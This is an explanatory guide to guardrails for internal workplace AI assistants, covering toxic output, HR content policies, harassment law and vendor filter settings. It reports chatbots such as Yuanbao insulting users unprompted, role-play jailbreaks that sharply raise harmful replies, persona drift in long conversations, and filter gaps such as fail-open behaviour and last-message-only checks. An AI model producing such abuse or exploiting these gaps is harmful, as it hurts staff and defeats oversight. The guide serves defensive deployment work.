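# Guardrails for internal AI pilots: filtering toxic output, detecting model drift and judging whether the safeguards are sufficient

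## How an internal AI assistant works and what can go wrong with it

An internal AI assistant is a chat program that an organisation gives its staff for drafting, summarising and finding answers in company documents. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can plausibly continue whatever text it receives. Few organisations build their own model. Most pay a provider, the company that makes or hosts the model, and connect their own software to it. The organisation that puts the assistant into use is the deployer. An internal pilot is a time-limited trial in which only the deployer's staff use the assistant.

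Governments have described some of these pilots in public. According to Apolitical's *GENAI*, Japan's Digital Agency began trying its platform on its own employees in May 2025. It opened the platform to several hundred people from a handful of ministries in January 2026, then began a pilot with around 100,000 employees in May 2026. In Britain, the Cabinet Office began piloting Assist, a tool for government communicators, in November 2023. According to Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025), Assist later became the first general-purpose AI tool approved for use across the UK government.

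### One question, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a company gives 500 of its staff an assistant that runs on a hosted model, and one of them asks whether unused leave carries over into next year. The software sends the model the question along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. The deployer might instruct the model to keep a professional tone, to answer leave questions only from company policy and to decline requests for comment on named colleagues. The employee normally never sees these instructions.

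In the next step, retrieval, the software fetches company documents and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. In HM Treasury's HERMeS assistant, an indexing program converts the documents in advance into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and a search service uses those vectors to find passages that fit the user's question. The designers choose which sources the search can reach. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, has documented a chatbot that searches only two government intranets. Users of Assist can switch retrieval off, according to the Cabinet Office.

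The model now has one long input containing the system prompt, the leave policy, any earlier messages and the question. It writes its reply a fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. One clean answer in testing is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean.

A filter may check the reply before it reaches the screen, and may have checked the question too. Such a filter is one kind of guardrail, a control outside the model's training that checks, limits or records the model's inputs or outputs. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), describes a filter for hate speech, abuse and profanity that scans text sentence by sentence and either blocks what it flags or replaces it with a notice. The explainer uses "guardrail" more broadly, to include company policies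 and the cleaning of training data.

Finally, the employee reads the answer and the system writes a log. DSIT's chatbot lists the sources under each answer and stores the chat history with users' ratings. The pilot team might not be allowed to read the logs, however. Massachusetts tells its employees, in *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, that the state logs basic activity for security, audit and compliance, and that anyone wanting to review the logs must go through legal and administrative processes. A team that plans to search its logs for toxic replies should get permission before launch.

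### Who controls which part

Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform layer (the model and the infrastructure that runs it), an application layer (the software that adds instructions and documents) and a usage layer (what people do with it). The customer's share of responsibility for these layers depends on what it buys. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, advises organisations to begin with a finished product such as Copilot because that leaves them the least to design and operate. In the 500-person pilot, which connects the company's own software to a hosted model, responsibility is divided roughly as follows.

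| Part | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The model and its safety training | Provider |
| Filters that come with the hosting service | Provider, which may open some settings to the deployer |
| Choice of model version | Deployer, from the versions that the provider offers |
| System prompt | Deployer |
| Documents and search | Deployer |
| Extra filters and their settings | Deployer |
| The assistant's log | Deployer |
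| Who may use the assistant, and under what rules | Deployer |

The provider may be two companies, one that trains the model and one that hosts it. Assist, for example, runs on an Anthropic model hosted on Amazon's cloud service, under an arrangement in which Anthropic never receives Assist's data. This protects confidentiality, but it also means Anthropic cannot examine a bad reply unless someone sends it one.

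Controlling the lower rows gives a deployer little visibility into the upper ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST, lists the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties among the gaps that affect every kind of monitoring. A deployer mostly has to judge the model by its output.

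### How toxic content arises at work

Toxic content is text that insults, harasses, threatens, sexualises or demeans people, as the organisation's written content policy defines it. ISG, a research and advisory firm, gives a similar list: insults, hate speech, discriminatory language and sexually explicit material. The policy matters because a quoted slur may be acceptable in the summary of a harassment complaint but not in a leaving card.

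Most obviously, an assistant may produce toxic output because a user asks for it. In tests reported in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 gave toxic replies to toxic prompts with probabilities above 98%, and mostly ordinary replies to ordinary prompts. The pattern is weaker in everyday use. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots, and on all five, more toxic users got more toxic replies (correlations of 0.45 to 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages and 3.2% of the chatbots', while a second detector, Detoxify, flagged 4.1% and 1.6%, so the two tools give opposite results on which side is more toxic. Workplace rates could well be lower, but public data cannot show whether they are.

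A retrieved document can also introduce toxic language. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Grok's makers blamed its antisemitic posts in July 2025 on an update that had left the chatbot susceptible to users' extremist posts. Companies have similar text in their old complaints, support emails and chat archives.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) isolated the effect of the documents by putting 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a set that included the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time with no documents and 41.3% of the time when the documents included the answer. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 26.0% and 90.7%. The models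 behaved most safely with random documents, partly because they replied that they had no information.

It is less clear whether harmless documents on a sensitive subject also make a model's answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) concluded that they do. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 9.2% with it, and the rate was still 7.9% when the retrieved documents were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear effect in only one of the five models they tested, Qwen-2.5-7B. Neither study tested the commercial models of 2026, and many of the questions concerned subjects like explosives and malware, so the findings apply to insults at work only by analogy. Still, passing a safety test without retrieval does not show that a model will be safe with access to a company's files.

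Occasionally a model produces abuse that nobody asked for. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a user asked Yuanbao, the chatbot of the Chinese company Tencent, to fix and modify code and received replies that included "Get lost". This happened twice within two hours, and the user said that the requests contained no offensive language. Tencent called it "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said that its logs showed no sign that a human had written the replies. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day and there had been no earlier reports, so a pilot of 500 may never encounter such a case, and its tests would probably not find one either. Because the requests were harmless, a filter on them would not have helped, and only a check on the replies could have caught the abuse.

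The last route to toxic output is a conversation that deteriorates over several turns. A month later a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year image, requested several changes, and received an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to abnormal output over multiple turns. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI had acknowledged the related problem that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. That work did not cover insults or harassment.

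The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models and used the models' internal activity to measure how close each stayed to its default character as a helpful assistant. The models stayed close to it when helping with coding and writing. They moved away in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature, and the further a model had moved, the more often it went on to answer harmful questions. The user's latest message predicted the model's position far better than it predicted the change from the previous turn. A question about leave therefore probably carries very little risk, while an employee who spends an evening telling the assistant about a bullying manager is more likely to draw it away from its default character.

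### What the provider's safety training leaves undone

Providers add safeguards before an organisation deploys a model. After initial training on text, they train the model further on selected conversations and human ratings of its answers, so that it tends to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Some also add classifiers, which are separate programs that label text. OpenAI uses them to block replies that go against its models' safety training.

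This works well against plain harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues put such questions to three models directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When they first told the models to play a character who would be likely to comply, the rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%. This kind of role-play is a common form of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model around its training. Steering the models' internal activity back towards the assistant character cut the rate sharply, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service does not have.

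Classifiers also miss harmful content, and OpenAI has said that its own usually do so because they rate the content as less severe than it is. No provider has read the deployer's content policy or past complaints. A provider trains one model for a very large number of customers, including novelists and police forces, and cannot know that a particular company forbids jokes about a colleague's accent. The deployer's guardrails have to cover such local rules. A filter that records its decisions also gives whoever must approve the pilot evidence beyond the provider's assurances.

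### False alarms and misses

Filters make two kinds of mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the 500 staff exchange 10,000 messages with the assistant in a month, counting questions and replies, and 100 of those are harmful under the company's policy.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable message | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |

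The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Because acceptable items are far more common, the filter would interrupt staff wrongly 198 times in the month and correctly only 80 times. Some of the wrongful interruptions would affect people with good reason to handle offensive language, such as an HR officer summarising a harassment complaint.

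Most filters give each text a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. As Krantz and Jonker explain, a lower threshold catches more problems but also flags more safe content, while a higher one raises fewer false alarms but may let some risks through. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better filter.

### Model drift

Model drift is a change in how a deployed AI system behaves across conversations, over weeks or months, whatever the cause. For example, the provider may have altered the model, or somebody in the company may have edited the system prompt. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for a shift in behavior within a single conversation.

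Machine-learning engineers had narrower terms for drift long before chatbots. Data drift means that the inputs change. If the pilot opens to warehouse staff, for example, users may start asking about shift rotas instead of expenses, and the January tests no longer represent the questions the assistant receives. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners still struggle to detect such shifts. Concept drift means that the right answer changes, for example when the company raises the carry-over limit from five days to ten or adds a newly coined slur to its content policy.

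Both older terms suit a fixed model in a changing world. A hosted model can itself change, so the broader definition is more useful for a pilot. However, it misses pure concept drift, where the assistant keeps giving the same answer it gave in January even though the policy has changed. A comparison with January's results shows nothing wrong, so only someone who knows about the policy change will notice.

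### What changes when the users are colleagues

An internal audience makes some of this easier. The deployer knows who the users are, can train them, and can hold them to existing conduct rules. Microsoft recommends updating acceptable-use policies for AI because users have far more influence over its output than over that of ordinary software. Strangers cannot provoke the assistant for fun, and a bad reply first reaches only one employee, although that employee can share a screenshot as easily as anyone else could.

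Other risks are greater with an internal assistant. It may have access to confidential files, and staff will paste in more, so a toxic reply can also leak private information. An insult that draws on somebody's sickness record is worse than a generic one. The targets are also likely to be people the user knows, and a cruel poem about a named colleague, written with the employer's software and passed round the team, could lead to a grievance. Staff may also give more weight to what an official tool tells them, so a demeaning remark about part-time workers in a draft policy can seem to have the company's backing.

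Rao and colleagues note that staff with an authorised AI tool may still take certain queries to their personal accounts. A filter that keeps blocking legitimate work gives them a reason to do so, and those conversations will not appear in the pilot's log.

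## Deciding what the assistant must not say

Some employees need the assistant to handle abusive text. A human-resources (HR) officer may have to summarise a complaint, a lawyer summarising harassment evidence needs the worst passages word for word, and a security analyst has to read threats to judge them. A filter that defines toxicity generally, as "hateful or abusive language" for example, would interrupt all three. It would also let through text that ought to worry an employer. The sentence "Now that she is pregnant, a less demanding role may suit her" contains no rude words, but a manager who acted on it could expose the company to a discrimination claim.

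The deployer needs a content policy that fits its own work before it chooses filters. Staff will use the policy to label examples, and some filters accept a written policy as input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for one such filter, recommends headers and clear categories rather than an essay, and that format also suits human reviewers.

### Writing the policy

1. **List the uses and users.** For each use, note who asks, which documents the assistant can search and who reads the result. "Summarise a grievance for the investigating manager" is specific enough to write rules for. "HR support" is not.
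2. **Name the harms.** Ask who could suffer from a bad reply, and how. Past grievances are a better guide than a vendor's standard list.
3. **Define the categories.** Give each one a sentence on what belongs in it and another on what does not. Add a rule for text that fits two categories.
4. **Set severity levels, with examples.** Reviewers will disagree about what "serious" means until they see a message on each side of the line.
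5. **Assign an action to each level.** The software can allow a reply, show it with a warning, hold it until a trained reviewer releases it, or block it.

A deployer that labels examples by severity, and decides separately which levels to allow, can tighten its policy partway through a pilot without relabelling them. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 test items into five severity levels, from benign to extreme, and then applied three policies to the same labels. The strict policy allowed only benign items, the moderate one also allowed low-severity items, and the loose one allowed everything below high severity.

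An organization that changes its policy on what the assistant must not say will have to test its filter again. The filter Qwen3Guard did best on users' prompts under a strict policy. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed harms and mistaken flags, was 19.2% lower under a loose policy, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy.

The same researchers judged a prompt by the harm it might lead to and a reply by the harm it contained. A workplace policy also needs this distinction, because an employee may ask for something vile and receive a polite refusal. The request might then be a conduct matter even though the reply contains nothing harmful.

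### A policy for an HR assistant

Suppose the company's HR team has an assistant that drafts letters and summarises grievances. The policy below covers its replies, and all the examples are invented. Anything milder than level 1 is allowed.

| Category | Level 1: warn | Level 2: send to review | Level 3: block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults: abuse of a person | Describes a complaint as "silly" | Calls an employee "useless" in draft feedback | Mocks an employee's disability |
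| Demeaning a group: contempt or stereotypes based on a legally protected trait | Asks for "young, energetic" applicants in a job advert | Assumes in a shortlisting note that mothers will not travel | Uses a racial slur |
| Sexual content: sexual remarks about people | Praises a colleague's looks in a leaving speech | Hints at a colleague's sex life | Describes a colleague in explicit sexual terms |
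| Threats: pressure through fear | Mentions unspecified "consequences" in a letter | Tells a complainant that they will regret going on | Threatens violence |

The policy also needs a rule for quotation. The assistant may repeat abusive words if they come from the case material, the reply attributes them to whoever wrote them, and the user belongs to the HR casework group. The rule checks the user's group rather than their stated purpose because anyone can type "this is for an investigation" and software can't verify it.

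*Borderline case 1.* An HR officer uploads a complaint and asks for a summary. The complaint includes a sexual message from a supervisor, and the reply quotes it in full. Taken alone, the quotation is level 3 sexual content. The assistant may include it because it meets all three conditions and the officer needs the exact words to investigate. In its guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, tells employers to consider how to investigate complaints promptly, impartially and thoroughly. That is hard to do with a tool that hides the evidence. If the summary added that the complainant had "invited the attention", the quotation rule would not protect that remark, because it would be the assistant's own.

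*Borderline case 2.* An HR officer asks for a funny leaving poem about a colleague's accent and says the colleague will not mind. One reviewer calls the poem a mild insult, level 1. Another calls it a joke about the man's national origin, level 2. The poem gets level 2 because the more severe label applies when two categories fit. The officer's assurance does not change the label. *What the law says*, by Britain's public workplace-advice service Acas, lists jokes and mimicking someone's accent to mock them as examples of unwanted behaviour. It explains that the law considers such behaviour from the point of view of the person on the receiving end.

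The policy should include both decisions as examples. Whoever reviews held replies must have permission to see the underlying HR case, or the review itself will breach confidentiality.

### What harassment law implies for the policy

Acas explains that, under British law, unwanted behaviour is harassment when it has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment. Written words can qualify, a single serious incident can be enough, and the person who complains need not be the target. The main statute, the Equality Act 2010, covers sexual harassment and harassment related to protected characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation.

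The American test is harder to meet. According to the EEOC's *Harassment*, offensive conduct based on a protected trait becomes unlawful when an employee must put up with it to keep the job, or when it is "severe or pervasive" enough that a reasonable person would find the workplace intimidating, hostile or abusive. Petty slights and isolated incidents are not usually unlawful unless they are extremely serious. As in Britain, the victim can be anyone the conduct affects.

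A content policy should therefore not depend on the user's intention or require a named target. It should also cover replies that are not unlawful on their own, because a filter that judges one reply at a time cannot detect a pattern that builds up over weeks. For this reason, the middle column of the HR table includes remarks that might not support a legal claim by themselves.

Since 30 October 2026, British employers have had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their staff, where previously they had to take "reasonable steps", as the business department announced in *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026). Acas' *Sexual harassment* explains that this means every step that is reasonable for the organisation, and that the duty covers harassment online. Acas also lists AI-generated sexual images as an example of sexual harassment. A pilot that lets staff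 generate sexual jokes about each other would be hard to defend under that standard. A filter alone would probably not satisfy it, because the measures Acas recommends are mostly training, a policy that people use and more than one way to report a problem.

In the United States, an employer is liable for harassment between ordinary co-workers if it "knew, or should have known" about it and failed to act promptly. If a pilot logs everything and its filter has flagged a string of abusive poems about one employee, the company may struggle to argue that it could not have known, even if nobody read the flags. The policy should therefore name the person who reads them.

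Boyle (2026), in *Federal*, reports that the US EEOC voted 2–1 in January to rescind its 2024 harassment guidance, but that federal, state and local anti-harassment laws have not changed. The EEOC's general page on harassment carries a notice that it is also under review, so a policy that borrows its wording should record the date it was copied.

### Where the law is untested

The easier case is when an employee uses the assistant to write something abusive and sends it. The law firm Wrigleys, in *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* (2025), treats the AI in this case as an instrument. The conduct is the employee's, and the employer can be liable for it in the usual way.

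The employer's liability is much less clear when the assistant insults an employee unprompted. Wrigleys thinks a harassment claim against the employer is unlikely to succeed, because the Equality Act requires conduct by a person and an AI system is not a person. The firm leaves open whether a court might treat the output as the employer's own conduct.

Wrigleys wrote before Britain extended employers' liability to harassment by third parties, but the change does not obviously close the gap. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* defines a third party as "a person" other than the employer or its employees, and the examples in Acas' *Third party harassment*, such as customers and contractors, are all human. The company that supplied the AI is a person in law, but Wrigleys doubts that supplying a tool amounts to harassment.

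American courts have begun to see related cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* describes claims by a Washington State Patrol trooper and a Nashville television meteorologist, who allege that their employers did too little about demeaning or sexualised AI-generated images of them. Because these claims concern how employers responded to the images, they do not settle who is responsible for what an assistant itself says.

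Wrigleys suggests that health and safety law may fit better, and New South Wales has taken that route. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of AI does not put workers' health and safety at risk. This rule avoids the question of whether software can harass. The main provisions still had no start date in mid-2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* describes this part of the Act as clarifying a duty that businesses already have.

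A deployer cannot settle who is liable for an unprompted insult and does not need to. The insult harms the employee either way, so the policy should treat it at least as severely as one that a user requested.

### Matching strictness to risk

The HR table would be too strict for an assistant that answers questions about leave, and too lenient for one that can send email. How strict to be depends on who reads the output, whether it informs a decision about a person, and whether the assistant can take actions. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) likewise ties the choice of guardrails to the use and its level of risk. One workable scheme has three tiers.

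| Tier | Typical use | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the person who asked reads the reply, and no decision about anyone depends on it | Allow | Warn | Block |
| Medium | Other people read the output, or it informs a decision about a person | Warn | Review | Block |
| High | The assistant can send messages, publish text or change records | Review | Block | Block |

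The HR assistant belongs in the medium tier because its summaries inform disciplinary decisions. If it also answers questions about leave, the deployer can put that use in the low tier, provided the software can distinguish the two uses. Otherwise, both should be in the medium tier.

A stricter filter does not deal with every risk in the upper tiers. In a disciplinary case, the more likely harm is a fluent summary that leaves out the employee's side of the story, and no toxicity filter will catch that. Someone has to compare the summary with the original documents before anyone relies on it. If the assistant can send messages itself, a person should approve each one before it goes out, so that an insult is caught before it reaches its target.

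### Checking that two reviewers agree

If two trained people read the policy and label the same message differently, a filter has no correct answer to learn or match. To test for this, two reviewers can separately label the same messages, such as 50 of the HR assistant's replies, as acceptable or unacceptable, and then compare their labels.

| | B: unacceptable | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
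| A: unacceptable | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| A: acceptable | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

They agree on 41 of the 50, or 82%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, though, even if both were labelling at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer A marks 40% of replies unacceptable and reviewer B marks 30%. By chance, they would both choose "unacceptable" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3) and "acceptable" 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), so they would agree 54% of the time. Their observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

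No score is a natural pass mark, and with 50 replies the margin of error is about 0.23 either way. The nine disagreements are more useful than the score. A was the stricter reviewer in seven of them, which suggests that the two reviewers read one of the definitions differently. They should find that definition, rewrite it and try again on new replies.

If two reviewers each mark two of 50 replies straight from the log as unacceptable, but choose different ones, they agree on 92% of the replies. Kappa is still slightly below zero, because they never agreed on what was harmful. The sample should therefore contain plenty of harmful and borderline text, some of it invented if necessary. Ding and colleagues made half of their test items benign and divided the rest equally among the four higher levels.

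When reviewers assign severity levels, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 as smaller than one between levels 1 and 3. Having an AI suggest the labels raised the pace in Ding and colleagues' project from roughly 25 items an hour to 90, but people and the AI agreed on only 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the replies. Two reviewers who start from the same suggestion may also agree because neither of them changed it. At 25 items an hour, each reviewer needs about two hours to label 50 replies from scratch.

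## Choosing the guardrails and deciding where each one acts

Once reviewers agree on the content policy, the deployer has to choose the controls to enforce it. The table lists ten, roughly in the order an employee's request reaches them.

| Guardrail | What it stops | What it cannot stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access and acceptable-use rules | Use by people outside the pilot, and some deliberate misuse | Carelessness, and abuse that nobody asked for | Staff time for training; no delay after sign-in |
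| Input filter | Openly abusive requests and familiar jailbreaks | An abusive reply to a harmless question | One check per question |
| Document permissions | Answers drawn from files the user may not open | Toxic text in files the user may open | Setup work; little delay |
| System prompt | Many lapses in tone | Instructions the model fails to follow | A little more text to pay for in every request |
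| Topic limits | Whole subjects, such as colleagues' looks | An insult in an answer on a permitted subject | A check on the question, the reply or both |
| Output filter | Toxic replies that it recognises, whatever caused them | Politely worded bias, and local rules it does not cover | A delay before text appears |
| Check against sources | Claims that the documents do not support | Accurate quotations of abuse, and omissions | A check on the reply and the documents together |
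| Limits on tools and actions | Actions outside a permitted list | Abusive text sent through a permitted action | Design work, and a check on each action |
| Human review | Mistakes that depend on context | Anything the reviewers do not see or misjudge | Staff time; the slowest control |
| Logging | Nothing at the time, but the team can find errors later | The first harm | Storage and access controls |

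Automatic checks usually add little delay. Microsoft estimates about 50 to 100 milliseconds for each check on its platform, so checking the question and the reply adds about 100 to 200 milliseconds. If the assistant also uses three tools, with a check before and after each, the eight checks add about 400 to 800 milliseconds in total. Some deployers use a second language model as a filter, which Google Cloud describes as highly customisable but slower and more expensive.

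### Controls on what reaches the model

Employees should sign in individually, even in a small pilot, because document permissions and the HR policy's quotation rule depend on who is asking. On Microsoft's platform, the software can specify a guardrail in each request that overrides the model's default. A company could use this to give HR caseworkers a looser filter for quotations while keeping the default for everyone else.

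An input filter works best against a direct request for abusive content and is weaker in long conversations. According to Microsoft, the harm checks in its standard chat interface cover only the user's latest message, so an employee who builds up a cruel joke over six harmless-looking messages may never trigger them.

The search software should enforce document permissions by returning only files that the user could open directly. This is much more reliable than retrieving a confidential file and telling the model to keep it secret. Permissions do not remove abusive language from files that the user is entitled to read, and the platform may not check those files for it. When the software marks retrieved text as a document, Microsoft offers one check for hidden instructions planted to control the model and another for whether the answer matches the document, but neither detects insults. If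 the assistant doesn't need old complaints and chat archives, the simplest protection is to leave them out of the search.

Retrieved text can also trigger a filter by mistake. In a 2026 thread on Microsoft's support forum, the user JDA reported that search results kept triggering the violence filter in a legitimate professional application. Rewriting the assistant's instructions in clinical language helped only partly.

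The system prompt is easy to change, but *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, a review by Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), notes that small changes in wording can produce very different replies and that a prompt cannot guarantee compliance. The prompt is suitable for guidance on tone, but rules that must always hold, such as who may read a file, should be enforced in software.

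Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets a deployer describe "denied topics", which its filter looks for in questions and replies. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes word lists, which match exact words and phrases. A list can catch a banned nickname but not a deliberate misspelling. "Comments on colleagues' appearance" would be a sensible denied topic for most staff, but "harassment" would stop the HR team from doing its job.

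### Controls on the reply and on actions

Every pilot should have an output filter, because a model can insult users unprompted, as Yuanbao did. The filter may not cover everything the model writes. AWS's filters, for example, exclude reasoning content, the working that some models produce before their answer. A deployer that shows this working to staff should check it separately or hide it.

A check against sources compares the reply with the retrieved documents. It can catch harmful statements that a toxicity filter would miss, although it does not detect toxicity itself. In the HR complaint example, it should pass the accurate quotation but may flag the added remark that the complainant had "invited the attention". Microsoft offers its version only as a preview, and not for agents (assistants that can use tools).

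A tool is a program that the assistant can call, for example to search a calendar or send an email. The safest limit is to leave out any tool that the pilot does not need. For the rest, the deployer can restrict which recipients and records the assistant can reach and how many actions it can take. Microsoft warns that checks on the model alone can leave tool use exposed, and its platform can also check what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The check before the call is more valuable because, as the software company TrueFoundry points out, the tool never runs if that check fails.

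Under Microsoft's rules, an agent's own guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the model beneath it, which makes a gap easy to create. If the deployer gives the agent a violence check on only questions and replies, nothing checks its tool calls for violence, however strict the model's settings were.

Human review takes a lot of time unless a filter selects the items. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 278 of 10,000 messages in a month. At 25 items an hour, the pace of unaided labelling in the FlexGuard project, reviewers would need about 11 hours to read the flagged messages and 400 hours to read all 10,000. Reviewers who read only flagged messages never see the ones the filter missed, so they should also read a small random sample of the rest.

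As far as staff privacy allows, the log should record which checks ran on each message, their results, the guardrail version and any errors. Otherwise, a month without flagged replies could mean that nothing went wrong or that the filter was not running.

### Block, rewrite, warn or only record

Blocking suits severe content, but a false alarm leaves the employee with no answer. Warning lets the user decide, which suits borderline text that nobody else will read.

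The Association of Banks in Singapore lists regenerating a reply or adding a qualifier to it as alternatives to rejecting the prompt. The software can also replace undesirable terms in the question, or have another model rephrase it. Rewriting may work well for the tone of a draft letter, but it is a poor choice for evidence, which an investigator needs word for word.

Recording without acting gives no protection, but it lets the team see how often a filter would have interrupted staff. Platforms differ in how freely they allow this:

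- AWS offers "Detect (no action)" as an ordinary setting, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*.
- Microsoft requires approval before a customer can switch its main filters to labelling only. However, its software can return a severity rating even for text that passes, so a deployer could show a warning whenever the rating is "low".
- On Google's enterprise platform, switching a filter off also switches off its ratings. A separate setting returns ratings without blocking anything, but Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes it as restricted to some customers.

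### Checking a whole reply or checking while it streams

Most chat programs display a reply while the model is still writing it, which engineers call streaming. A filter that waits for the whole reply has the most context, but the employee sees nothing until the model finishes. As a compromise, the AWS and Microsoft platforms by default check each chunk of text before releasing it.

Small chunks can leave out the context that makes a quotation acceptable. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about eight words, for agents. A filter that examined only those words might catch a slur but miss the "he allegedly called her" before it.

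Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which displays the text at once and checks it in the background. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text. AWS cannot mask personal data in this mode, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The advantage of asynchronous filtering is speed. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists switching to it as a remedy that some users have reported for slow, jerky output.

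Microsoft gives internal development tools as an example of a suitable use. That is reasonable for code, but a general staff assistant should keep the default, because an employee will probably have read an insult by the time the software removes it.

Blocking a question rather than the reply also saves some money. Microsoft charges for evaluating a blocked question, but if the filter blocks the reply, it charges for the question and everything the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

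### When the filter itself fails

When a filter is unavailable or too slow to answer in time, the software can "fail open" (continue without the check) or "fail closed" (refuse the request). According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its platform fails open. The request completes normally, and an error message in the returned data is the only sign that the content wasn't filtered. Software that ignores this message would display an unchecked reply as if it had passed. A deployer should ask its provider how the current version behaves, then test how its own software handles the error.

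Some companies send all their AI requests through a gateway, a program that applies common rules to them, and can choose there whether requests go through when a guardrail fails. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide for the AISIX gateway, sets the option for this, "fail_open", to "false" in its example.

If each of five checks works 99.9% of the time, each is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An assistant that refuses to answer whenever any of them is down could be unavailable for 3.6 hours a month. One that keeps answering may let harmful messages through, though possibly not many. In the 500-person example, staff and assistant exchange about 63 messages per working hour, of which 1% are harmful, so an hour without a filter would let through fewer than one harmful message on average. That may be tolerable for an assistant that answers questions about leave, but not for one that can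 email customers.

### Default settings on three platforms

The same pilot would start with very different protection depending on where it ran.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Google Gemini | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Blocks medium- and high-severity hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in questions and replies | Adjustable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | The deployer creates a guardrail, and its software names it when calling the model |
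| What a deployer can change | The threshold for each category, separately for questions and replies | The threshold for each category | The strength for each category, separately for questions and replies; also topics, words and the message users see |
| What it cannot freely change | Switching the main filters off requires approval | Built-in child-safety protections | The predefined harm categories |

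Microsoft's default threshold is too lenient for the HR policy. It lets low-severity hate through, and Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." The HR policy sends a much milder insult, "useless", to a reviewer. The deployer can lower the threshold without asking permission.

Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters are off by default because the model's own behaviour is safe enough for most uses. A company that disagrees has to turn them on. Google Cloud's documentation for the enterprise platform gives the same default, but one of its code examples still labels medium as the default, so setting the threshold explicitly is safer. On the enterprise platform, the adjustable filters check only the model's replies.

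The labels on content filter settings are easy to misread. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting. On Microsoft's platform, a "High" threshold blocks only the most severe content, and one Microsoft guide wrongly calls the low threshold "least restrictive". A pilot's approval record should therefore state what the filter blocks, such as "blocks everything rated low or above", rather than "set to high".

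The ratings also measure different things. Microsoft rates how severe the text is, while AWS rates how confident the filter is that the text is harmful. A filter can be highly confident that a mild insult is an insult, so AWS's levels cannot replace the severity levels in the content policy. Google's enterprise platform uses both probability and severity by default when software sets the filter, but only probability when someone sets it in the web console.

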